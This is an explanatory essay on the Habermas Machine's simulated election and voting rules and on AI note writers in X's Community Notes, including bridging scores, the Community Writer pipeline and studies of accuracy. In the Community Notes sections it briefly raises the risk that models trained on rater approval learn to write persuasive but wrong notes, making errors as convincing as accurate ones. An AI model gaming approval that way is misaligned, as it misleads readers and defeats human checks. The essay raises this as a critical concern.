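Before the group sees a statement, the system runs a simulated election. A writer model with 70 billion parameters reads the question and all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters takes the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. For five people, this gives 80 scores. The system turns each person's scores into a ranking of the drafts, and the voting rule picks the winner. To offer the group several statements, the system repeats the procedure. In the second round, both models also use the critiques.

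Different feedback trained the two models. The writer learned by supervised fine-tuning on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. Participants' rankings trained the reward model, after the team had split each ranking into pairs (a ranking of four statements gives six). The training used the Bradley-Terry formula with one addition:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(q,o_i,y_1) - r(q,o_i,y_2)\big).$$

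Here $q$ is the question and $o_i$ is person $i$'s written opinion. Because the opinion is part of the input, one network can give the same statement a high score for one member and a low score for another, which makes it a personalised reward model. Quality ratings also played a minor role in training, through an extra task of distinguishing high-quality statements from low-quality ones. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

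The Habermas Machine combines supervised fine-tuning with best-of-16 selection. The writer is not trained on the rankings, which affect only the choice among its drafts. The design comes from a predecessor that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They deliberately ignored agreement when choosing the writer's training examples, so that the selection step could choose among drafts with a variety of positions. Selecting among drafts also lets a developer change the rule for combining preferences without retraining either model.

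### What an average protects and what a vote protects

The 2022 system combined predicted agreement with a welfare function, a formula that turns several people's satisfaction into one number for the group. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted agreement and $n$ the number of people, the group's score is

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 1$, where it would divide by zero, the geometric mean replaces it. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts.

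Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. Two of them love statement A and three mildly dislike it, while nobody minds statement B.

| Statement | Five people's ratings | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 3, 3, 3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

A has the higher average. B wins a majority vote, because three of the five people rank it higher. B also wins under a rule that counts only the least satisfied person, and the welfare function switches from A to B at an $\alpha$ of about 1.6.

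The average takes strength of feeling into account, and A wins because the two enthusiasts gain more from it than the other three lose. But averaging works only if one person's 7 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate to get their way. If the three who dislike A gave it a 1 instead of a 3, its average would fall to 3.4 and B would win. Exaggerating wouldn't affect a vote between the two, because those three already rank B first. A vote favors the majority, however slight their preference. The worst-off rule protects whoever is most unhappy, but it lets one person overrule four.

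Bakker and colleagues tested several welfare functions on people and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. Part of the reason may be that their reward model was also trained on comparisons, which don't set a fixed zero point for each person's scores. Adding the same amount to all of one person's scores doesn't affect which statement has the highest average, but it can change who appears least satisfied. The training data therefore provided little information for identifying the least satisfied person, which the worst-off rule requires.

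Rankings avoid this problem because such a shift leaves each person's order unchanged. The developers explain the move to rankings in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They consider it questionable to compare the strength of preferences between people, and they worry that participants could gain an advantage by overstating theirs.

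### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Habermas Machine combines rankings with the Schulze method. If one statement beats every other head to head, the method always elects it, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose the same five people, in the same order, rate a third statement, C, at 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. B beats A by three votes to two, A beats C by four to one, and C beats B by three to two, so the majorities form a cycle.

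The Schulze method resolves circles by comparing chains of victories, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. A beats C directly with four votes. C's only chain to A runs through B, with three votes at each step, so A ranks above C. Between A and B, the strongest chain in either direction has a strength of three, so a tie-break decides. The method has at least ruled out C, which two people strongly reject but which would have won if the choice had been only between B and C.

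The DeepMind team chose this rule because it resists vote splitting. A model that writes 16 drafts will produce several that are nearly the same. If three of five people favour a compromise that appears in three versions, a count of first choices could give each version one vote, and the other two people's favourite would win with two. Under the Schulze method, the extra versions don't reduce the compromise's chances of winning if everyone treats them as interchangeable.

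Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, doubt that this is the right property for finding common ground. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins, no matter how many neutral statements there are. They propose a proportional veto instead, which lets every group of voters block statements in proportion to its size. With five people and 16 statements, one person could block the three they like least. Two people together could block any statement if they both preferred the same ten others to it.

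In their simulations, which used preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that are poor common ground by this standard. But a veto usually leaves several drafts, so another rule still has to choose between them.

### The comparison with human mediators

The 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

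The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and length affected all the judgements. Participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the article's opening summary lists perceived fairness among the improvements.

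The system beat briefly trained amateurs by 56 to 44, which does not show that it would beat professional mediators. The human mediators also had no critique round in which to improve. The developers consider speed and scale the system's greater advantage, since it wrote statements in seconds and people needed several minutes.

Trust in machines may also have helped. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. But a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, reported in Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, much as the Austrian internet users preferred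 human moderators. The Germans were judging the idea of AI facilitation, whereas the British participants had read the system's statements.

### Which part of the system earns the approval

The developers ran ablations, which remove one component of a system to see how much it contributed. They reported in 2026 that highly endorsed statements were due mostly to the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the voting rule together. This is consistent with the 2022 results, in which Bakker and colleagues' full system did significantly better than the same fine-tuned model without the final selection step. In more than 70% of comparisons, participants also preferred the full system's statements to those of a model that had only a prompt.

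Selection can help only if the predictions are good. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests a Habermas-style procedure with small open models and automatic scoring. On its main error measure, where lower is better, the procedure scored 15.54 with one candidate, and so no selection, and 15.55 with 50. A second model's evaluation gave 12.20 and 12.82. No people judged the statements, so the test doesn't contradict DeepMind's ablation, but it suggests that extra candidates help little by themselves. DeepMind's reward model was trained on thousands of people's rankings, and the developers found it more accurate than a much larger prompted model.

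The critiques also helped. In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they had just worked on, so the team ran another experiment with 245 participants. All of them wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements written with the critiques higher than those written without them.

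### Less division, and a drift toward the majority

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within groups by asking people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Their index is the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. On average, the index rose by about eight points. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one net change of side in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

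In 75 further groups, participants rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and the index didn't change. These participants only read and rated texts, although the article's summary describes this as a direct exchange of views. Mediated statements therefore had more effect than exposure to opinions, but the experiment didn't compare them with a conversation. Convergence was similar in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

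To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers converted the texts into numerical vectors and placed them on a line from "no" to "yes" for each question. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because minority members had more to criticise.

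Participants, however, tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can therefore give a minority more than its share of the text even as members of that minority move towards the majority. The weights are also averages over many groups, and Chooi and colleagues object that they guarantee nothing to the minority in any particular group.

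The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Division fell by a similar amount. Opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between these shifts and any lean in the machine's statements. The sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, which real citizens' assemblies usually include, so nothing in the procedure would have corrected a false belief that the whole group shared.

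### Is agreement the right target?

The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) relays a report in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were using his name for publicity. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

Several political theorists have described the misunderstanding in detail. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, writes that for Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Habermas values the exchange itself, in which people give reasons, answer each other and perhaps revise what they want. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure instead write and rank alone, and the system treats their preferences as something to satisfy. Volpe (2025), in *Toward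 an Artificial Deliberation?*, also sees problems with the kind of agreement such a system generates, its moral inclusiveness and the idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

The developers' 2026 paper addresses these points without naming the critics, who published after its first presentation in April 2025. They argue that common ground need not mean consensus. A statement can set out where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the next discussion an agenda, and participants remain free to reject the statement. They also mention surveys in which participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view.

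This answer is good on what the system can write but weaker on what its training rewards. A statement that sets out a disagreement wins only if participants rank it above one that glosses over the disagreement. Rankings are also only relative, so they produce a winner even when everyone dislikes every option, just as comparisons between replies cannot teach a moderator to stay silent. The procedure already asks participants to score how strongly they endorse each statement, so an organiser could publish a statement only if everyone's score was at least neutral.

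*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a narrower objection about the evidence. High endorsement could mean that people reasoned their way to common ground, or that the model found a wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The experiment with the withheld critiques shows that the content of people's objections affected the result, but a vaguer wording could also have met those objections. The independent judges found the statements informative, which is some evidence against vagueness in groups of five. The developers warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could lead to short, bland statements.

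### Who makes the political choices?

Palomo Hernández also objects that the developers present efficiency, fairness and scale as neutral goals when each involves a political choice. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so they decided what was open to debate. He concedes that the system doesn't require this, since participants could choose their own topics.

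His criticism of its fairness is weaker, because it relies on the 2022 averaging rule, which the Habermas Machine replaced with a vote. But his general point still holds. In the example with five people, choosing between an average and a vote means choosing between A and B, and the participants made neither choice.

The developers reply that a separate voting rule at least makes the decision visible. A language model that simply writes a compromise weighs people's views in ways nobody can inspect, whereas an organiser can replace the Schulze method with a rule that gives minorities more influence. They accept that a fair rule is not enough, because the reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes. They therefore suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. This would matter a great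 deal, because participants currently vote only on the drafts that survive the simulated election and never see the others. The paper leaves open who should train and run such a system.

Zaghouani summarises a broader objection by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that technical fixes for deliberation take the politics out of it and bypass the parties, unions and movements that normally stand between citizens and the state, so people take part as isolated individuals. The system's developers admit that private, text-based mediation offers little chance to build trust or empathy. They see the system as one stage in a longer process, and suggest using it to draft a party's platform or negotiate the wording of legislation between parties. Those uses would involve organised groups, but nobody has tested the system on people with real interests at stake, who would have good reason to misstate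 their opinions.

### Using the method on a live thread

The Habermas Machine cannot run a discussion, because it doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or deal with abuse. The developers leave such tasks to human moderators or other systems. Its participants answered a set question in private, so they could not insult each other.

The selection method could still serve a moderator. In the thread about the cycle lane, a model could draft 16 replies, including questions, warnings and notes of context, predict how each resident would rank them, and post the one that wins the vote. Posting nothing could be one of the 16 options if the people whose rankings trained the reward model had also been able to rank it. The resident who told the others to go back to the city would presumably rank every warning last and be outvoted, but under a proportional veto among five people, that resident could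 strike out three of the warnings.

Unlike finding common ground, moderation sometimes has to protect a person from the group. If four residents enjoyed mocking the fifth, any majority rule would let them vote down every warning. A forum that used predicted rankings would first have to decide which matters its members may vote on and which its rules already settle.

Scale is another obstacle, since the experiments involved groups of at most five or six people. For 1,000 people, the developers propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then across each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the result at every level. But 216 people could decide the outcome if they held six of the ten seats at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters. Seating people at random would make this unlikely.

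### Replacing the participants as well

In a later system, AI agents take part for people, so their time is no longer a limit. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then joins discussions on its own. The agents write the opinions, propose the group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Users can correct what their agent wrote, and a weekly email points them to the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented them. Bakker, who helped build the Habermas Machine, is a co-author.

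The site had hosted 140 discussions when the paper was written. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have differed from the rest, but the pattern suggests that agents without fresh instructions fall back on what the underlying model would have written anyway.

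That would undermine the purpose of predicting each person's ranking separately, because a vote among near-copies of one model mostly reflects that model's preferences. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people at least wrote the opinions and ranked the statements selected by the simulated election. DeepMind ran all of those experiments in one country, so a replication by another team, with participants who can also talk to each other, would be more informative than a larger simulation.

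## Community Notes: an AI writer trained on what raters found helpful

The Habermas Machine learned from a few thousand people who had signed up for experiments, whereas Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on volunteers who rate notes on a live platform. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank R Street, counted more than 33 million of their ratings between September 2025 and March 2026. By June 2026, an AI writer built around such ratings was producing about half of the notes X showed to its users.

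A Community Note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, that appears under a post to correct it or add context. Volunteers propose notes and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The system began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced versions of it. Notes don't remove anything, and nearly all of them use the same strategy, adding context. The main strategic choice for an AI writer is therefore whether to write a note at all.

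### How the bridging score works

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average of these ratings would favour whichever political side had more raters. X instead calculates a bridging score, which is high only when people who usually disagree both judge a note helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the calculation as

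$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u\cdot f_n.$$

Here $r_{un}$ is the model's predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$. The constant $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ reflects how generous this user is. The number $f_u$ represents the user's viewpoint, and $f_n$ represents the note's slant. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two match and lowers it when they are opposed. The bridging score is $i_n$, the note's appeal after allowing for generosity and viewpoint.

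The algorithm fits all these numbers together, using only the record of who rated which notes and how. It isn't given users' political views, but Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint numbers on X follow politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones. The fitting procedure attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, so praise from one side alone adds little to a note's score.

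Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, every user has $i_u = 0$, and every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or -1. Raters on one side like note P and those on the other dislike it, while note Q has no slant.

| Note | Bridging score $i_n$ | Slant $f_n$ | Predicted rating at +1 | Predicted rating at -1 | Average if 80% of raters are at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | -0.4 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

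P has the higher average only because its supporters outnumber its opponents by four to one. If the two sides were equal in size, its average would be 0.3. Q has the higher bridging score whatever the mix of raters. (The formula is linear, so it can predict impossible ratings such as -0.4.) X generally requires a score of about 0.4, so it would show Q but not P.

A bridging score protects people only against the divisions that the algorithm has found. Suppose a note insults a group that makes up one in twenty raters on each side, and everybody else likes it. The average rating is still about 0.95 on both sides, so the note gets a high score.

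These ratings can also teach a model when not to intervene, unlike the scores that Jundi and colleagues' annotators gave to Llama's replies. Raters judge whether a note belongs under a post, and they can give a note a low rating because the post doesn't need one. But they only judge posts for which somebody has written a note, so the ratings contain little information about misleading posts that everyone missed.

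### The proposal to train on community feedback

Li and colleagues, who included three members of X's Community Notes team, proposed that language models and people should both write notes, but only people should rate them. The ratings would train the models, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, much as the Habermas Machine's reward model predicts each participant's agreement. The system would put the predicted ratings into the scoring formula to calculate the draft's expected $i_n$, and use it as the reward for fine-tuning.

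In the example with P and Q, the choice of reward determines whether fine-tuning shifts the model toward P or Q. In the exact solution for preference-based fine-tuning, with $\beta = 0.25$, rewarding the average rating would multiply the odds of writing P rather than Q by 1.08, while rewarding the bridging score would multiply the odds of writing Q rather than P by about 5.

Li and colleagues also name four risks. Models could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or settle into one bland, inoffensive style. They could propose more notes than people have time to rate, and human writers could lose interest. To counter blandness, the researchers suggest rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research as well as those with high predicted scores.

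X admitted AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025, and any developer can run one. X's rules reward raters' approval even if nobody fine-tunes a model. A writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that are rated helpful minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500, so writers that raters like soon dominate the supply of notes.

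### How the Community Writer decides what to post

The largest of these systems is the Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, built and evaluated. All of them work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the owner of X. Their system combines most of the methods for steering a model by human judgements, in this order:

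1. A small neural network predicts whether a post will get a helpful note, based on what happened to earlier posts. The system drops posts with poor prospects.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each, or decline to write. One is the standard Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, has had further training on Community Notes data.
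3. A small model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each version, which is best-of-$n$ selection with $n$ of at most 3.
4. Several filters check the chosen drafts. One is another specially trained Grok model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and a third checks whether the sources match any pictures or video in the post.
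5. Once people start rating a note, a deletion model checks the results every minute and withdraws the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The system intervenes far less often than the prompted facilitators that Tsirmpas and colleagues tested. The largest stream it monitored in June 2026 contained 682,889 posts. The first step kept 116,649 of them, Grok drafted notes for 76,787, and the filters let through notes on 8,981, so the Community Writer proposed notes on 1.3% of the posts in the stream. X eventually showed notes on 946.

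Grok was not especially selective, drafting a note for about two thirds of the posts that reached it. Most of the selection happened in the smaller model before it and the filters after it, which together removed most posts and drafts. This supports giving the decision to intervene to a separate classifier trained on how people received earlier interventions. Failed notes also reduce the Community Writer's daily limit, a strong incentive to be selective that an ordinary forum's moderator lacks.

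Miller and colleagues say that CN Grok's training used information about what people had previously found helpful, but they don't name the algorithm or the reward. CN Grok may have learned from a predicted bridging score, as the 2025 proposal recommended, or by imitating successful notes.

### What the June 2026 figures measure

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of the notes shown as helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. Human writers and other AI writers together needed nearly four times as many ratings per note shown. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

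These figures come from X, which runs the system, though it also publishes the underlying notes and ratings. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found something similar in an independent count of an earlier period. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

The figures do not show how much CN Grok's training contributed, because they describe the whole system, which also chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes that do poorly. Deletion alone saves ratings, because a note withdrawn after three ratings uses fewer than one that stays up and collects fifty. Miller and colleagues acknowledged this difference by applying the deletion model to other writers' past notes in a simulation, but the simulation does not compare a trained writer with an untrained one.

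A better test could build on how the system already submits notes. When CN Grok's note and the standard Grok's note both pass the filters, the system normally submits only CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could submit both. Comparing the ratings of these pairs would help show what the training and the different prompts achieved, but Miller and colleagues do not report the comparison. It would also miss any improvement in how often CN Grok's drafts pass the filters, because it would cover only drafts that had passed.

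### An independent writer without special training

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Both had worked on the 2025 proposal, but they built and tested this system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. They did not fine-tune either model on ratings, so the community's past preferences influenced the notes only through the prompts and a final check with X's small model that predicts helpfulness.

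The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Altogether, these notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The table shows the average percentage of helpful ratings per note.

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6 | 68.1 | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 89.6 | 76.8 | 12.8 |
| Right | 73.1 | 67.5 | 5.7 |

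The AI notes got better ratings from all three groups, though by a smaller margin on the right. Li and Bakker also fitted a curve to the individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. For a rater with viewpoint $f$, the AI notes' estimated advantage is $0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$ on the scale from 0 to 1. This is about 0.10 at the centre and at -0.5, but only 0.01 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55 it is negative, so the curve predicts that strongly right-leaning raters prefer human notes. A simple curve can fit poorly at its ends, but "better ratings across viewpoints" describes the averages of broad groups and may not hold for everyone in them.

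The advantage shrinks further in direct comparisons. In 21,978 cases, the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71% of these cases, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, or about 54 to 46 without the ties. When Li and Bakker compared the notes' bridging scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46.4% of the time, with a margin of error that just includes an even split. The AI notes therefore look clearly better on average ratings, but only about as good as human notes on the same post.

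### Why timing distorts the rate of helpful notes

Of the AI notes, 13.07% reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. This is partly because people can write a note as soon as they see a post, while X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer, and the human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes.

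The number of ratings matters because the scoring algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero, and the pull has more effect on notes with few ratings. In a simplified version, a note whose $k$ ratings all point to a score $s$ receives $ks/(k+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. If $s$ is 0.45 and $\lambda$ is 5, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.37 and a note with 51 scores 0.41. With a threshold of 0.4, X would show only the note with 51 ratings, although raters liked both equally.

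Li and Bakker tried several ways to correct for this. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached helpful status. Among 405 notes written within an hour of a competing note by the other kind of writer, the rates were 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 versus 0.18), but the difference in how many reached helpful status was too small to be reliable. Timing therefore seems to explain most of the AI writer's lower success rate, and correcting for it doesn't seem to reveal a large AI advantage.

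R Street found a much bigger gap in the opposite direction. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. That comparison covered all posts, including obscure ones where a human note might never get the ten ratings it needs in practice to be rated helpful. AI writers can only choose among posts that users have already drawn attention to. On the posts Li and Bakker studied, human notes also succeeded 18% of the time, so the choice of posts probably explains much of R Street's gap.

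The AI writer's clearest weakness was deciding when to intervene. On posts with both AI and human notes, critical raters said no note was needed 36.6% of the time for AI notes and 25.7% of the time for human ones. The AI writer often treated jokes, satire or personal opinions as factual claims. In R Street's larger sample, "not needed" was also the most common complaint about AI notes. Raters thought the AI notes were better sourced and less biased, so these models had become more reliable at writing acceptable notes than at judging when one was needed.

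### Are helpful notes accurate?

An error in a note matters more if people act on the note. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. That study predates X's AI writers, so it does not show whether their notes have the same effect, but it does show how much an inaccurate note could reduce reposts of an accurate post.

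The most direct way to check accuracy is to have people who know the subject compare a sample of notes with the evidence. Allen and colleagues did this for notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues cite this result in support of Community Notes, but it covers only one topic and was published in 2024, before X allowed AI writers. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of the Community Writer's notes. Miller and colleagues measured ratings, speed and coverage, none of which shows whether a note is true.

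Other evidence suggests that raters catch some errors and miss others. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used an automated procedure to check health notes that people had rated helpful, and 14.0% failed its correctness test. Two experts then reviewed 89 notes that had been rated helpful but failed the test. The study concludes that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. The 14.0% is an automated estimate for health notes in general, so it does not give an error rate for AI notes.

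*Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Among posts with a proposed note flagging them, 27.5% of those Grok judged false had a note displayed, compared with 15.5% of those it judged true. If we treat notes on true posts as errors, raters approve a mistaken note a little more than half as often as a correct one. If 10% of proposed notes were wrong, rater approval would reduce the share of errors among displayed notes to about 6%. If a model learned to make its mistaken notes as convincing as its accurate ones, that share would return to 10%.

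The real filter could be better or worse than this. Grok may have misjudged some posts, and 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts it judged true addressed framing, context or minor details without disputing the main claim, so they can be correct even when the post is true. The calculation mainly shows that an approval process can be useful and still reduce the share of errors by less than half.

Li and Bakker's ratings data offer weaker evidence of a similar problem. Raters who criticised AI notes called them incorrect about as often as raters who criticised human notes (24.0% and 22.6%), but they complained less about bias and poor sources. The AI notes also cited outlets with somewhat better ratings for factual reporting, though a note can still misreport a reputable source. More neutral language and better links could raise a note's score without making its claims more accurate.

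Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations, but only tied with coached debaters when it had to match human message length and speed. A short note may therefore give AI less room to persuade.

A false note can also do harm before anyone approves it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written draft that claimed a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was recent. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. A US senator repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Raters also blocked other AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term. The human check kept these notes off the posts, but it could not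 stop people from sharing a draft.

### Have the notes become bland and uniform?

There is less evidence on uniformity. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer than the human ones (36 words against 27), harder to read and slightly less toxic. In R Street's data, every AI note contained a link, as did 88% of human notes. These results compare the average AI note with the average human note. To find out whether AI notes all sound alike, researchers would have to compare them with each other, as Low and colleagues did with the opinions that HABERMOLT's agents wrote.

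There is some reason to expect the Community Writer's notes to be uniform, because it chooses drafts with a model trained on past approval and rejects those that resemble recent failures. Miller and colleagues describe no reward for an unusual style or approach, although the 2025 proposal recommended one. However, the AI writers do cover contentious subjects. R Street found that 15.8% of their notes on political subjects were shown, compared with 5.7% of people's.

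Uniform coverage is more worrying than uniform style, which may not matter much in a two-sentence correction. When a few systems write half the notes, a language they handle badly or a kind of joke they misread affects thousands of posts. Indicator reports that AI contributors' choice of languages and topics already reflects how their developers set them up. Thousands of human writers have biases too, but are less likely to share them.

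### Are the raters overwhelmed?

Raters' time was scarce before AI writers arrived, and it still is. In June 2026, 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. The Community Writer reduces the demand on raters by filtering and deleting its own notes. R Street found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for people, although the choice of posts probably also helped. But raters marked AI writers' notes as not needed 277,282 times. At R Street's assumed minute and a half per rating, that took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

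Asking raters for more detailed feedback seems to make the shortage worse. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions published up to 5 May. The revisions generally improved the notes' scores, especially when Grok adopted suggestions that challenged the main claim. But only 1.8% of the versions were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

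A lack of ratings was a major reason. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even counting everyone who rated any version. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision needed favourable ratings from a largely new group. Most of these raters were experienced contributors, and their views were more polarised than those of people who rated ordinary notes. A model trained on their suggestions would learn the preferences of the most active users.

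The suggestions also show how hard it is to teach a model when not to write a note by having it revise one. About a fifth of them were comments on Community Notes policy, typically on whether the post needed a note at all, and Grok rarely incorporated these. It incorporated criticism of sources much more often, in 37.7% of cases. The difference is partly due to the format, since no revision can satisfy a rater who thinks there should be no note.

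### Are human writers giving up?

Fewer people are writing notes, but it is hard to say how much AI writers have contributed to the decline. Indicator reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in each month of 2024, and that the number later mostly declined. In another article, Indicator describes research by Zhou and Hou on the three months after X introduced Grok. It reports that requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly compared with the trend before the launch. Users could now ask Grok whether a post was true and get an answer immediately, which may have made writing a note seem less worthwhile. That drop would be due to the chatbot rather than to AI note writers, since it began before X admitted them.

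R Street found no sign that AI writers were displacing people up to March 2026. People wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But that total could stay steady while the number of human authors fell, if the remaining ones wrote more. The period also ended before AI writers produced half of all displayed notes.

Miller and colleagues argue that AI writing adds to human work instead of replacing it. Among posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. They infer from the 42% that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and did not feel the need to write another. The 42% could equally be a sign of replacement, since some of those people might have written a note if the AI had not been there first. X could test this by delaying AI notes on a random selection of posts and counting how many people write one. If AI notes only add to human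 work, the delay should not change that number.

Losing human writers would also affect future training. Li and colleagues expect people to write better notes than AI on breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on social context. If fewer people write these notes, the training data will contain fewer good examples of the notes that are hardest for AI writers.

### The defence that people still decide

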